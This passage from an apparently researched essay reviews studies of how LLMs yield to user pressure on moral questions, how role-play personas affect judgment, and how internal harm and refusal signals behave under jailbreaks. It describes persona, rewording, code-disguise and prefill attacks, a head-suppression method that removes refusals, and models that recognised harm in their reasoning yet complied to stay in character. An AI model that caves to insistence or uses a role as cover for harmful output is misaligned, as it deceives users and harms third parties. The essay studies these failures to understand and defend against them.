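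Kim and Flanigan tested two other explanations, but neither test answers this objection. The first explanation was that models are less confident about morality than about facts. When models were over 90% confident, misleading nudges changed 41.2% of their moral answers and 19.3% of their factual ones. This shows that even confident moral answers change easily, but it doesn't give the ratio, and a model can be confident about answers unrelated to the labels.

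The second was that the moral questions are ambiguous. The researchers looked only at questions on which at least seven of the nine models had agreed, and the moral ratio stayed close to 1, at 0.94. But the models' agreement with one another doesn't show that they agreed with the labels. The counts in the paper show that their first answers matched the labels in 12,390 of 24,282 cases (51%). The objection applies to this subset as well as the full set.

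The subset contains about two-thirds of the moral questions, whereas nine models answering by coin toss would reach such agreement on only 18%. The models were evidently not guessing at random, yet their shared answers had almost no relation to the labels. A shared tendency to choose the first option could produce this pattern, since the researchers balanced the position of the right answers. A mistake in converting the original questions into two-option form could also produce it. Either would help explain why GPT-4o scored only 48.6% on questions about everyday morality.

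The claim that models are insensitive to direction on moral questions is therefore unproven. To test it, researchers could pick moral questions that models answer well above chance whichever order the options appear in, recalculate the ratio, and compare it with the ratio for factual questions of similar difficulty.

The objection applies less to the rates of switching, because they don't depend on the labels. A bare statement that other people disagreed changed more than a third of the moral answers, and stronger statements changed more than weak ones did. The models differed widely, with GPT-4o switching about 14% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 65%. Some of these switches may still have happened just because text was added, as with Llama and the neutral stories. Testing the models with a note that recommended neither option would show how many.

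Following such a note is also not always wrong. Expert agreement is good evidence about a fact, and perhaps some evidence about a moral question that experts have studied. Each question started afresh, so the models were deciding with a hint rather than abandoning a view they had just expressed.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering made models easier to sway on moral questions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they switched because they answered too hastily. When Kim and Flanigan asked the models to write one or two sentences of reasoning first, the rate of following misleading nudges rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the rate for helpful ones rose from 36.8% to 51.0%. GPT-4o's rate for misleading nudges rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. When GPT-4o could reason at any length about moral questions with a note from experts, it followed misleading advice 56% of the time,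 compared with 10% without reasoning.

The average overstates how general the rise in switching is. About two-thirds of the increase comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model whose switching rate rose from 11.5% to 90.7%, and three of the nine models switched less often when they reasoned. Also, because the note always recommends the option the model first rejected, any change of answer counts as following it. Unless the first answers also involved reasoning, some of these changes may come from the reasoning and not the note.

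Kim and Flanigan then examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and followed a misleading note. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer followed the note in 35% of cases. On moral questions, this happened in only 16% of cases, and the reasoning was flawed in 82%. In one example, a model argued that staying up late to help one's boss was morally acceptable because it was common. A model classified the cases, and "right" again means agreement with the doubtful labels. If the pattern holds, though, pressure on moral questions tends to affect the reasoning before the model gives its final answer, much as Tennant and colleagues suspect.

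An instruction to judge independently of other people's opinions had the opposite effect, cutting the rate for misleading nudges to 16.3% and the rate for helpful ones to 17.2%. This is useful against manipulation, but a model that ignores more advice of both kinds has not become better at telling good advice from bad.

Reasoning didn't make models much steadier in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study either. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form of the question changed, only slightly fewer than ordinary models. Verdicts were less stable when a model reconsidered its initial view in its written reasoning. But reconsidering may not be the cause, since different models tended to reconsider their views on the same posts, probably because those posts were hard.

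### Model size

*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models are always steadier, as the distractor results might suggest. It used 23 vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each model judged whether the behaviour in a captioned picture was acceptable. In one test, a simulated user then told the model up to five times that it was wrong, without giving a real argument. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models in six families abandoned their judgment, averaged over three kinds of moral question.

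| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72% (3B) | 88% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 78% (4B) | 90% (27B) |
| Qwen3-VL | 81% (2B) | 71% (30B) |
| InternVL3 | 51% (2B) | 14% (38B) |
| InternVL3.5 | 69% (4B) | 17% (38B) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 97% (7B) | 17% (34B) |

Liu and colleagues warn that stronger models can be more sycophantic. In Qwen2.5, each larger model did give way more often. But in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 the middle-sized models were the steadiest, and in the other three families the largest model was far steadier than the smallest. Size alone clearly doesn't explain these differences, which most likely come from training. None of these models is close to the current frontier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best systems.

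The rates look alarming partly because the user had five attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 16% chance of giving way on each would give way at least once in 58% of conversations (1 − 0.84^5). A control in which the user only asked the same question five more times would show how much the denial adds. In a different test, a tick or a cross pasted onto the picture changed only about 12% of judgments, which is some evidence that content matters.

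### Telling reconsideration from caving in

Either a reason or pressure can change a model's verdict on the lie to the aunt from wrong to acceptable. The size of the change doesn't show which one caused it, because a strong reason should change the verdict a lot. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the new reason alone would have changed the verdict, and whether the pressure alone would have.

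Researchers could find out by giving the same model three different follow-up messages of similar length. In the first, the nephew reports that his aunt has told the family to stop explaining what they want money for. In the second, he says that everyone in the family agrees with him. In the third, he just asks again, which shows how often the verdict changes by itself. A model that reconsiders should change its verdict more often after the first message than after the third, and about equally often after the second and third. A model that gives in to pressure will change its verdict after the second, and a rigid one won't change it after any of them.

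A reason should also have the right amount of influence. The aunt's remark might soften the model's verdict, but it shouldn't lead the model to approve of any story the nephew invents. If he then admits that she never said it, the model should return to its original verdict. If the verdict stayed soft, that would suggest the model was accommodating him.

To check why a model changed its moral judgment, a tester can start a new conversation with the same model and present the facts that came up in the first one, leaving out the user's insistence and opinion. If the model reaches the new verdict, the facts were probably enough to change its judgment. If it returns to the old verdict in repeated runs, something else in the conversation caused the change, most likely the pressure. The facts should be presented in more than one order, because models give so much weight to whatever comes last.

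The check is least reliable when a message is both evidence and pressure. A doctor's opinion about a treatment can rightly change a model's advice, even if she offers no argument. Researchers can test such cases by varying how much the speaker is likely to know while keeping the tone equally insistent. A model that responds to evidence should give the doctor's opinion more weight than the nephew's on medical questions, but not on whether he may lie to his aunt.

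Tennant and colleagues came closest to this design by varying the reasons and the user's opinion separately. Their frontier models changed their judgments much more in response to new reasons than to opinions, at least in everyday dilemmas, which is hard to explain if models merely agree with whoever is speaking. But their user stated his opinion only once, and politely. The studies with repeated or emphatic pressure used weaker models and offered no good reasons for comparison. They also measured verdicts, whereas persuading a model to carry out an objectionable request tests its conduct. These studies therefore leave open whether the best models can still tell a reason from a demand when a user persists.

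## What role-play shows about a model's own moral judgment

When a user asks a model to play a scoundrel and give an opinion on lying to an aunt, the answer shows what the scoundrel thinks. It isn't obvious that the answer also shows anything about the model's own judgment, or even that the model has a judgment of its own apart from the role. Researchers therefore have to establish whose moral competence a role-play experiment tests before they can use it to show that this competence was missing or blocked.

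### Speaking for a villain and working for one

Suppose a novelist asks a model to write a scoundrel's speech, and the model writes one in which he argues that old people have no use for money and that a good lie is a kindness. Writing the speech doesn't show that the model has lost its moral views, just as performing it on stage wouldn't show that an actor had lost his. A convincing speech may even be slight evidence of analytical competence, because the writer has to know which objections the scoundrel must avoid.

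Now suppose the nephew tells the model to stay in character, gives his aunt's name and address, and asks the scoundrel for a letter he can post tonight. Playing a role does not excuse the model if it writes the letter, just as an actor who picks a spectator's pocket while playing a thief has still stolen a wallet. The letter will deceive the aunt whoever the model was pretending to be. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make the same point in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* about models that can send email or use a bank account. A user who has sent real money to a swindler would take little comfort in knowing that the program was only playing a part.

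The text alone doesn't always distinguish the two cases. The novelist may want the scoundrel's letter for chapter five, and it might match the nephew's almost line for line. The difference is where the letter will go, which the model has to infer from clues such as a real address. A model that misses the clues has made a factual mistake, but its moral judgment may be sound. If it notices them and writes the letter anyway, it has used the fiction as an excuse. The distinction disappears for a few outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, which are just as usable when a character in a novel recites them.

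### Questionnaires answered in character

Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models from six families, with each model playing 100 different characters in turn. They asked each question ten times per character and kept the models' randomness low.

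The researchers define two quantities. Moral robustness, R, is the steadiness of a model's answers within a role. For each character and question they take the standard deviation of the repeated answers, average all these deviations to get σ̄, and invert the result:

R = 1/σ̄.

Moral susceptibility, S, is the amount by which answers differ between roles. For each question they find the model's average answer as each character, then take the standard deviation of those averages across the characters, τ. Susceptibility is the mean over the 30 questions:

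S = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₃₀)/30.

A model can score high on robustness, as the term is used here, and still change its answers with the role. For example, if a model played only two characters and answered 4 to everything as a sergeant and 1 to everything as an anarchist, it would have a susceptibility of 1.5 and unlimited robustness.

| Family (number of models) | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
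| Claude (2) | 92–108 | 0.75 |
| Gemini (2) | 10–28 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT (5) | 10–14 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama (2) | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek (2) | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok (2) | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), and model size had no systematic effect. Susceptibility varied much less. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly more susceptible, but neither that trend nor the differences between families were statistically significant.

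Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness and that the earlier training on text mainly determines susceptibility. This is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after post-training, and companies also differ in the text they use. The 33-fold gap in robustness reflects a small absolute difference, because R is the inverse of how much a model's repeated answers vary. Answers varied by about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model, and by about 0.3 for the least steady models.

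These answers can't by themselves show that a model has lost moral competence. One character raised the models' average rating for authority from 2.6 to 4.6, and another lowered their rating for care from 4.1 to 2.9. The models were told to answer as the character, so if the descriptions suggested a traditionalist and a rather cold person, the models answered correctly. A model with a susceptibility of zero would be failing to play the roles. To find out whether a role had damaged a model's own judgment, the researchers would have needed to end the role and ask again.

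Even when a model isn't playing a role, its questionnaire answers may not reflect its moral judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as itself, rated care 2.0 on average, the lowest of the 15 models. This is probably due more to how it handles rating scales than to any indifference to harm.

### The default character behind the role

If a model has moral dispositions, they might show in the roles it plays. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to play 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model deducted points for anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good people (3.14) and egoists (2.71).

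Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weaker portrayals of scheming characters to safety training, which discourages the deceit and manipulation these roles require. But the models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. Moral scruples are unlikely to explain that, and scheming characters may simply be harder to write than good ones.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the role from the model more directly. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did when they removed the character's personality and motives but kept the name, location and memories. A judging model classed each action by how hard the character pushed, from giving way to "crossing a line" by force, threat, theft or deception.

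In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model without the persona already acted in a way the persona would accept. In about one in six, it held back where the persona would have pressed. Yet when a persona called for crossing a line, five of the six models did so about 80% of the time. The models' caution affected how they played their roles but didn't usually stop a character from doing wrong. That caution also looks more like timidity than conscience, since only seven of 240 replays ended with a goal achieved and the most common ending was a standstill in which everybody waited.

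Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity to see whether a role changes more than what the model says. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play figures such as Darwin, who accepted claims now known to be false. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it barely changed the probe's output.

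Training the model in the role sometimes had a deeper effect. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on a description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised them by 0.12. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time after the first method and 62% of the time after the second.

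A prompted role seems to leave a model's factual beliefs mostly intact. This is encouraging for the view that moral judgment also survives role-play, but Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test moral judgment. They also acknowledge that a probe may detect something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### Two accounts of who is speaking

Shanahan and colleagues view a language model as a simulator that can produce countless characters. They write that "it is role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. They therefore reject the suggestion, implied by calling the model an actor, that someone is still there when the play is over.

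"Role play with large language models" illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A model that says it has thought of an object may not have picked one, and may only give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. The paper argues that the model similarly never commits to one character, but keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. On this view, a jailbreak that produces threats shows that the model can play a threatening character, but doesn't expose the model's true nature.

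Their account covers only models that have had no post-training, and they say the effect of further training is unclear. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) address that effect in *The Persona Selection Model*. Like Lazar, they think post-training brings forward one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They argue that its traits largely explain how the post-trained model behaves.

Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from models that were trained to slip security flaws into code and went on to express a wish to harm people. When the user's message in each training example asks for flawed code, the same training no longer has this broad effect. What the model learns depends on what the behaviour implies about the character who produces it. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully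 in a school play.

They also found signs of the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages, the version without post-training was close to even between the two outcomes. This is hard to explain if the model takes on the Assistant's character only when writing the Assistant's turns.

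What lies behind the Assistant is still an open question. It may be a neutral simulator with no aims, another character playing the Assistant, or something with alien aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe these possibilities and don't claim to know which is right.

### Who has the competence

If everything a model says is role-play, moral competence belongs to the characters it plays, and the model itself only has the ability to simulate competent, incompetent and wicked ones. When the nephew swaps the adviser for the scoundrel, he replaces one character with another without changing the adviser's mind. We then can't say whether "the model" kept its competence until we specify which character we mean, though we can still ask how easily a user can bring out the wrong one.

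If post-training creates a stable Assistant, then the Assistant is what has or lacks the competence, and the nephew's letter has two possible explanations. The Assistant may have stayed in control and played the scoundrel as a person would, in which case it wrote a harmful letter, and that counts against its practical competence. Or the role may have displaced the Assistant, so that its dispositions had no influence on the letter. Its competence would then be closer to masked, like that of the person drugged by a stranger, but a system whose good character is so easily displaced isn't safe.

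If Lazar's untested hypothesis is right and the persona loses its coherence in situations far from its training data, no character has moral competence in those situations. That would undercut one reason he notes for shaping models through character, the hope that a character will carry over to new situations better than the alternatives. His hypothesis also predicts that the model's answers should fit no character, because the model has fallen back into a jumble of preferences. If the model had instead switched to playing a scoundrel, its bad answers should fit together, since a scoundrel has a consistent outlook.

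### Drift from the default

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models move from their default persona. The researchers had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant, so the researchers could place any reply on a scale from the assistant to characters quite unlike it.

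They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing a user who was not attempting a jailbreak. The models stayed near the default when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

The further a role prompt moved a model from the default in its first reply, the more likely the model was to give a harmful answer when next asked a harmful question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the default. Persona jailbreaks, which Millière also describes, succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Without them, models gave harmful answers to the same questions at most 4.5% of the time.

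These correlations don't show whether distance from the default causes the harm, so Lu and colleagues held the internal activity of two of the models within the range typical of the assistant. Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who dealt in inside information. With the intervention, it still accepted the part but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused, roughly as a decent person would when playing the broker for someone who wanted real tips.

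The result suggests that persona jailbreaks work partly by displacing the model's default persona, and that a model can play a villain while keeping the default persona's judgment. But the researchers had to hold that persona in place from outside. All three models are well behind the most advanced ones and answered without reasoning first, so newer models may keep their default persona more reliably.

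### When the stakes become real or the role ends

If a model's default persona still controls its behavior during role-play, the model should step out of character when the fiction turns real, as an actor would on noticing that a fire on stage is real. To test this, a user could start with a harmless scene between the scoundrel and an invented aunt, then give a real aunt's address and ask for a letter to send her. A control conversation would ask for an equally detailed letter to the invented aunt. A model that stops only in the first conversation is responding to the change from an invented recipient to a real one, while a model that stops in both is reacting to the topic.

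Shanahan and colleagues' account allows for a model that stops, because human writing includes plenty of performers who break character. Testing whether stopping depends on the part would help decide between the accounts. If there are only characters, a scrupulous one should refuse to write the real letter and an unscrupulous one should carry on. If a stable Assistant is playing them all, it should stop regardless of the part. The difference between the angel and the demon suggests that in the three models Lu and colleagues tested, the part often determines whether the model stops.

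The end of the role is also revealing. In the conversation with the broker, without the intervention, Qwen first answered every unethical request. The user then asked some ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the model's internal activity gradually returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though nobody had told it to drop the role. We would expect this if the model tends to return to its default persona on its own, but the evidence is a single conversation, and the model did not refuse in the other half of the runs.

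A fault in Paul, a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, provides more systematic evidence. The model began to refer to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to software that supplied the instructions describing Paul only at the start of a session. When he reproduced the fault and added automated check-ins, the model showed some sign of losing the role in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when the instructions came with every message. When he restored the instructions within a conversation, the model resumed the role in all five attempts.

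The change was easy to miss because some sessions seemed to recover after the user objected, and the model chatted normally again. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these models who was speaking, one answered as Paul and 17 identified themselves as Claude, even though the whole history of being Paul was still in their context. He concludes that a model can have full information about a character without speaking as that character.

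The reversion fits a trained default, but the model may instead have been following the surrounding software's own instructions, which stayed in place throughout. A lively conversation with a person also kept the model answering as Paul in all 20 sessions without the persona's instructions, so the default didn't return automatically. The experiment tested only which name the model answered to, not whether a moral judgment comes back with the name.

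To test that, a user could ask the model whether the lie to the aunt is wrong, have it play the scoundrel for a while, announce that the scene is over and ask again. If the model still condemned the lie, that would show that the role had done no lasting damage, but it wouldn't decide between the accounts, since an improviser now playing an honest adviser would also condemn it. Repeating the test after different roles would tell us more. If the model is equally firm after playing a scoundrel, a saint and a tax lawyer, it has a stable judgment to return to, but if it is more lenient after the scoundrel than after the saint, its verdict still depends on the role it has just played.

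## Does a model still recognise harm while it complies?

A model that writes the nephew's letter may have detected, at some stage of its processing, that the letter would hurt the aunt. That would support the view that competence is present but blocked. If the model never detected the harm, it may be unable to detect harm in such a request, or the attack may have hidden the harm, as a forged prescription hides a crime from an honest pharmacist.

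If models still recognise harm while they comply, that would rule out a simpler version of the missing-competence view, on which they comply because they don't notice the harm. It would not refute Millière, who thinks models know about the harm but weigh it badly.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of thousands of numbers, and it updates the list layer by layer. Researchers can record these numbers for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

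direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

The further a new request lies along this direction, the more the model's activity resembles its activity on the harmful set. A probe, the kind of classifier Sturgeon and colleagues used for factual beliefs, makes a similar measurement after training on labelled examples.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information. A detective can work out the time of day from shadows in a holiday photograph, even if the photographer never thought about it. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes that told harmful prompts from safe ones with about 99% accuracy from the middle layers of Llama 2 7B onwards. They warned that this does not mean the model relies on the distinction when it refuses.

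To show that a model uses information about harm, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction whose removal largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction influenced refusal, but it might have represented harm or only the act of refusing.

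### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In a chat model's input, a few formatting markers follow the user's message and signal that the answer comes next. When the researchers removed these markers, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms after the model has read the request. They therefore recorded the models' internal activity at the last token of the request and at the last marker before the answer.

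The most informative cases were harmful requests that a model mistakenly accepted. The model's activity at the end of such a request resembled its activity for other harmful requests, but at the last marker after it, the activity resembled that for harmless requests the model accepted. Activity at the first point therefore seemed to reflect harm, and activity at the second seemed to reflect what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

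Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions mean different things. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a request about baking a cake changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that only triggered refusals should have pushed the model towards "No", so this is good evidence that the harm direction affects how the model answers questions about harm.

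The same test reveals less about the refusal direction. Adding it left the answer about the cake at "No", which the researchers took to mean that the model's judgment of harm hadn't changed. But it also changed the answer about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No", though the model presumably hadn't come to think that bombs were safe. The direction may just make negative words more likely. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that it may work in this shallow way.

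Jailbreak prompts generally produced a low refusal signal, but for some of them the harm signal stayed high. Persuasion seems to have been among the attacks that often left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector that read this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests, caught 17.8%. Retraining models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

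### A harm signal that fades before the answer

Harmful and harmless requests often differ in topic, so a supposed harm signal may partly be a signal for subjects such as weapons. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the average difference in activity between the two sets, first without role-play (r) and then with it (d), and calculated how much of the original difference survived:

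share retained = (d · r) / (r · r).

A share of 1 means the full original difference remains, and a share of 0 means none of it does.

The study covered four open models, three of which still refused often enough under role-play to allow a comparison. In their late layers, when role-play overturned a refusal, the share was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the share just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The models seem to have distinguished harmful requests from benign ones while reading them, then largely lost the distinction by the time they began to reply.

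Two of these models received a standard system message with the plain requests but not with the role-play, so the role-play wasn't the only change. Gemma, which had no such message in either condition, showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues then added the lost difference back just before the answer. In some settings this restored refusal in every case, although they had calculated the edit from the same requests they tested it on. Related edits also reduced harmful compliance on new requests, but one of them raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Because Gemma then refused almost everything, that edit didn't restore its sensitivity to harm. The experiments show that role-play changes something refusal depends on, but they don't show that it changes the model's recognition of harm.

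Another kind of attack supplies the beginning of a compliant answer and leaves the model to continue it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a probe detected harm as strongly when small models complied with such an attack as when they refused (0.91 to 0.98). Adding the harm direction back during the first half of the answer raised refusals to 42%, while adding it at double strength during the second half raised them to only 6%. Kwon attributes most of the attack's effect to models' general tendency to continue the text so far. Because that tendency has nothing to do with morality, this is one of the clearer cases of interference between mechanisms.

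Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Successful attacks suppressed a few vulnerable heads, mostly in the early layers, while others in the middle layers became more active. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads in Llama 3 8B made the model comply with about 95% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Suppressing 21 randomly chosen heads made it comply with 4%.

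The signal that remained under attack was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Average activity in the middle layers was 44% lower in Llama 2 and 28% lower in Llama 3 than for the same harmful requests without an attack. Yin and colleagues measured activity along the refusal direction, so this signal may not be the harm signal that Zhao and colleagues isolated.

### Attacks that hide the harm

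Other attacks seem to weaken the model's recognition of harm. He et al. applied their probes to seven kinds of jailbreak on five older models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classed attacks that used nested fictions or code as safe at every layer. They classed some automatically refined attacks as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests seem safe to the model.

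A reading of "safe" might mean only that the model was about to comply, which is already clear from a successful jailbreak. This could explain part of the result. The probes used by He and colleagues read the activity at the last token of each prompt, roughly where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal but not for harm. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into vocabulary, the clearest results were words such as "Sure" and "Sorry".

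*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal after it. It also measured the harm signal while the model wrote its answer. The table gives the results for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns, and the separation between the harm and refusal signals appeared in all five model families examined.

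| Kind of attack | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Reworded request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

A single explanation is therefore unlikely to fit all jailbreaks. The persona attack fits the idea of blocked performance, since the model registered the harm and complied anyway. The code disguise looks more like deceived perception, and Millière's reply that models recognise pretexts when asked doesn't address this case. The reworded requests are puzzling because they succeeded despite a strong refusal signal.

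The last column matters most for deciding whether being deceived excuses the models. It shows that their harm signal rose while they were writing the harmful answer, and they didn't stop. A pharmacist who fails to spot a forged prescription has done nothing wrong, but if she notices the forgery while counting out the pills, she should stop.

Chua and colleagues calculated the direction of this signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so their measurement shows only that a model's activity differs between the two. The difference could come from the subject of the text, without the model recognising that it should not be writing it.

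In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) found that models reasoning about ethical trade-offs detected harm in their early layers and then suppressed that signal.

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, although some teams also ran checks on models with about 70 billion. Larger models might retain the harm signal better, or the signal might affect their answers more reliably.

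### Harm in the written reasoning

A less technical way to look for recognition is to check whether a reasoning model's trace mentions the harm. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 400 role-play scenarios, each pairing a character with a harmful request. The 80 characters, from paragons to villains, came from Yi and colleagues' set.

Four of the models produced visible traces. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each trace identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy. It also checked for eight ways of excusing bad conduct from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments about these excuses 97% of the time. The table shows the results for villains.

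| Model | Trace identified the risk | Trace argued for staying in character | Model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% |

These percentages cover all the villain scenarios, including those the model refused, so they only put limits on how often a model recognised the harm and then complied. Qwen3-32B identified the risk in 66% of scenarios and complied in 86%, so it did both in 52% to 66% of them. Between 60% and 77% of its harmful answers therefore came after a trace that identified the risk. The range is 57% to 76% for DeepSeek and 38% to 74% for Qwen3-8B.

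Models often recognised harm and complied anyway, but less often than the paper's headline figure implies. Qin and colleagues write that in 92% of successful jailbreaks with villains, the trace identified harm and then justified complying. Their table rules this out, because even on the most generous assumptions the traces identified a risk in only about 76% of those jailbreaks.

GPT-OSS-20B recognised the risk most often and almost always refused, usually by dropping the role. The other three models usually complied even when they recognised the risk, and the traces suggest that they did so in order to play the role properly. Qin and colleagues call this "moral justification", by far the most common of the eight excuses.

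The name "moral justification" is misleading here. In Bandura's theory, it means presenting harm as serving a worthy purpose, such as defending one's country. Qin and colleagues counted any argument that the model had to comply to stay faithful to its character. This is closer to following the user's instructions than to finding a moral excuse, and it fits Millière's picture of helpfulness winning out over harmlessness. Qwen3-8B made this argument in 93.9% of scenarios but complied in 73.5%, so in at least a fifth of scenarios it made the argument without complying.

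The character Qwen3-32B played had a large effect on its compliance, even when the requests were equally hard to refuse. Without a role, the model complied with 60% of the requests assigned to paragons and 60% of those assigned to villains. With the roles, compliance fell to 16% for paragons and rose to 87% for villains. The model could therefore refuse many of the requests it granted without a role.

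A written trace may not show what caused the answer. To check, the researchers asked a judging model to predict from the trace alone whether the model had complied. It was right 93.5% of the time, which they take as a sign that the traces contain more than excuses made up afterwards. But a trace can predict an answer without causing it. A trace that sketches the harmful answer would make prediction easy, whatever led the model to write it.

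A better test would be to delete the passage about staying in character and let the model continue from the rest of its trace. If the model then refused, the passage probably contributed to its original compliance. A model may also represent a harm internally without mentioning it in the trace, so traces could understate recognition as well as overstate its influence. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that traces are only a proxy and recommend comparing them with internal measurements.

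### From recognising harm to moral competence

A harm signal that survives a jailbreak shows that the attack blocked something, though possibly much less than moral competence. A smoke detector still detects smoke after someone cuts the wire to its siren, but the cut has only disabled an alarm. The detector could never fight fires, tell burnt toast from a house fire, or understand why fire matters.

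Models' harm signals do a little more than detect harm, since Zhao and colleagues could change a model's answer about harm by changing the signal. But they asked the model only whether a request could cause harm. The nephew and the woman who needs her passport back both want a letter containing a false story, and both letters could cause some harm. A signal that was equally strong for both requests wouldn't help a model decide which letter to write, because that requires comparing who would be hurt, how badly and for what purpose.

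The signal may not represent a single idea of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. The model could have a general concept of harm that takes different forms, but it could equally have several narrow detectors, such as one for weapons and one for fraud.

Researchers could test this by keeping the topic the same and changing the details that make the request harmful. The nephew might ask for £20 instead of £2,000, or the aunt might be rich, or she might have agreed to the story as a family joke. If the harm signal rose and fell with these details, it would reflect more than the topic. Chowdhury and colleagues did part of this with matched pairs that keep the topic and remove the harmful aim, but the pairs don't vary how serious the harm is.

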